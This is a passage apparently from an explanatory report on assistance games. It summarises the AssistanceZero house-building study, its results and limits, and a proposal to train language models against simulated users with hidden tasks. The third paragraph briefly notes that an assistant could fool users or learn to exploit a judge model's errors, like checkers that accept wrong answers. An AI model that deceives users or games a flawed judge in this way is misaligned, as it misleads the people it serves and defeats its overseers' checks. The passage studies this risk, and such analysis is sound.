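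They then compared it with two assistants modelled on the usual ways of training language models. One predicted what the person would do next, like a program that completes code, and the other imitated an expert helper. These saved the simulated person only 4 or 5 of 245 building actions, whereas AssistanceZero, the assistance-game version, saved about 65. In a study with real people, each participant built the same house alone and with different helpers. They rated the imitating assistant 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

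This is good evidence that a machine can plan while it is uncertain about a very large set of rewards. The experiment was favourable in other ways, since the unknown reward was always a house and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the assistant with full RLHF, because judging single moves such as a step to the left would have been hard. They also trained it against a fixed model of the person, which leaves out the person's side of the game, including any teaching. They measured help with building, so they did not test the off-switch argument.

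They suggest applying the method to language models by treating each message as an action. A simulated user would have a hidden task, and a second language model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less to gain from fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. This setup replaces the human rater with a model whose errors the assistant could learn to exploit, as it could with the checkers that accept wrong answers.

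More recent work also seeks methods with guarantees. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the person and the assistant each learn their own policy, without a coordinator. It presents efficient algorithms and compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.
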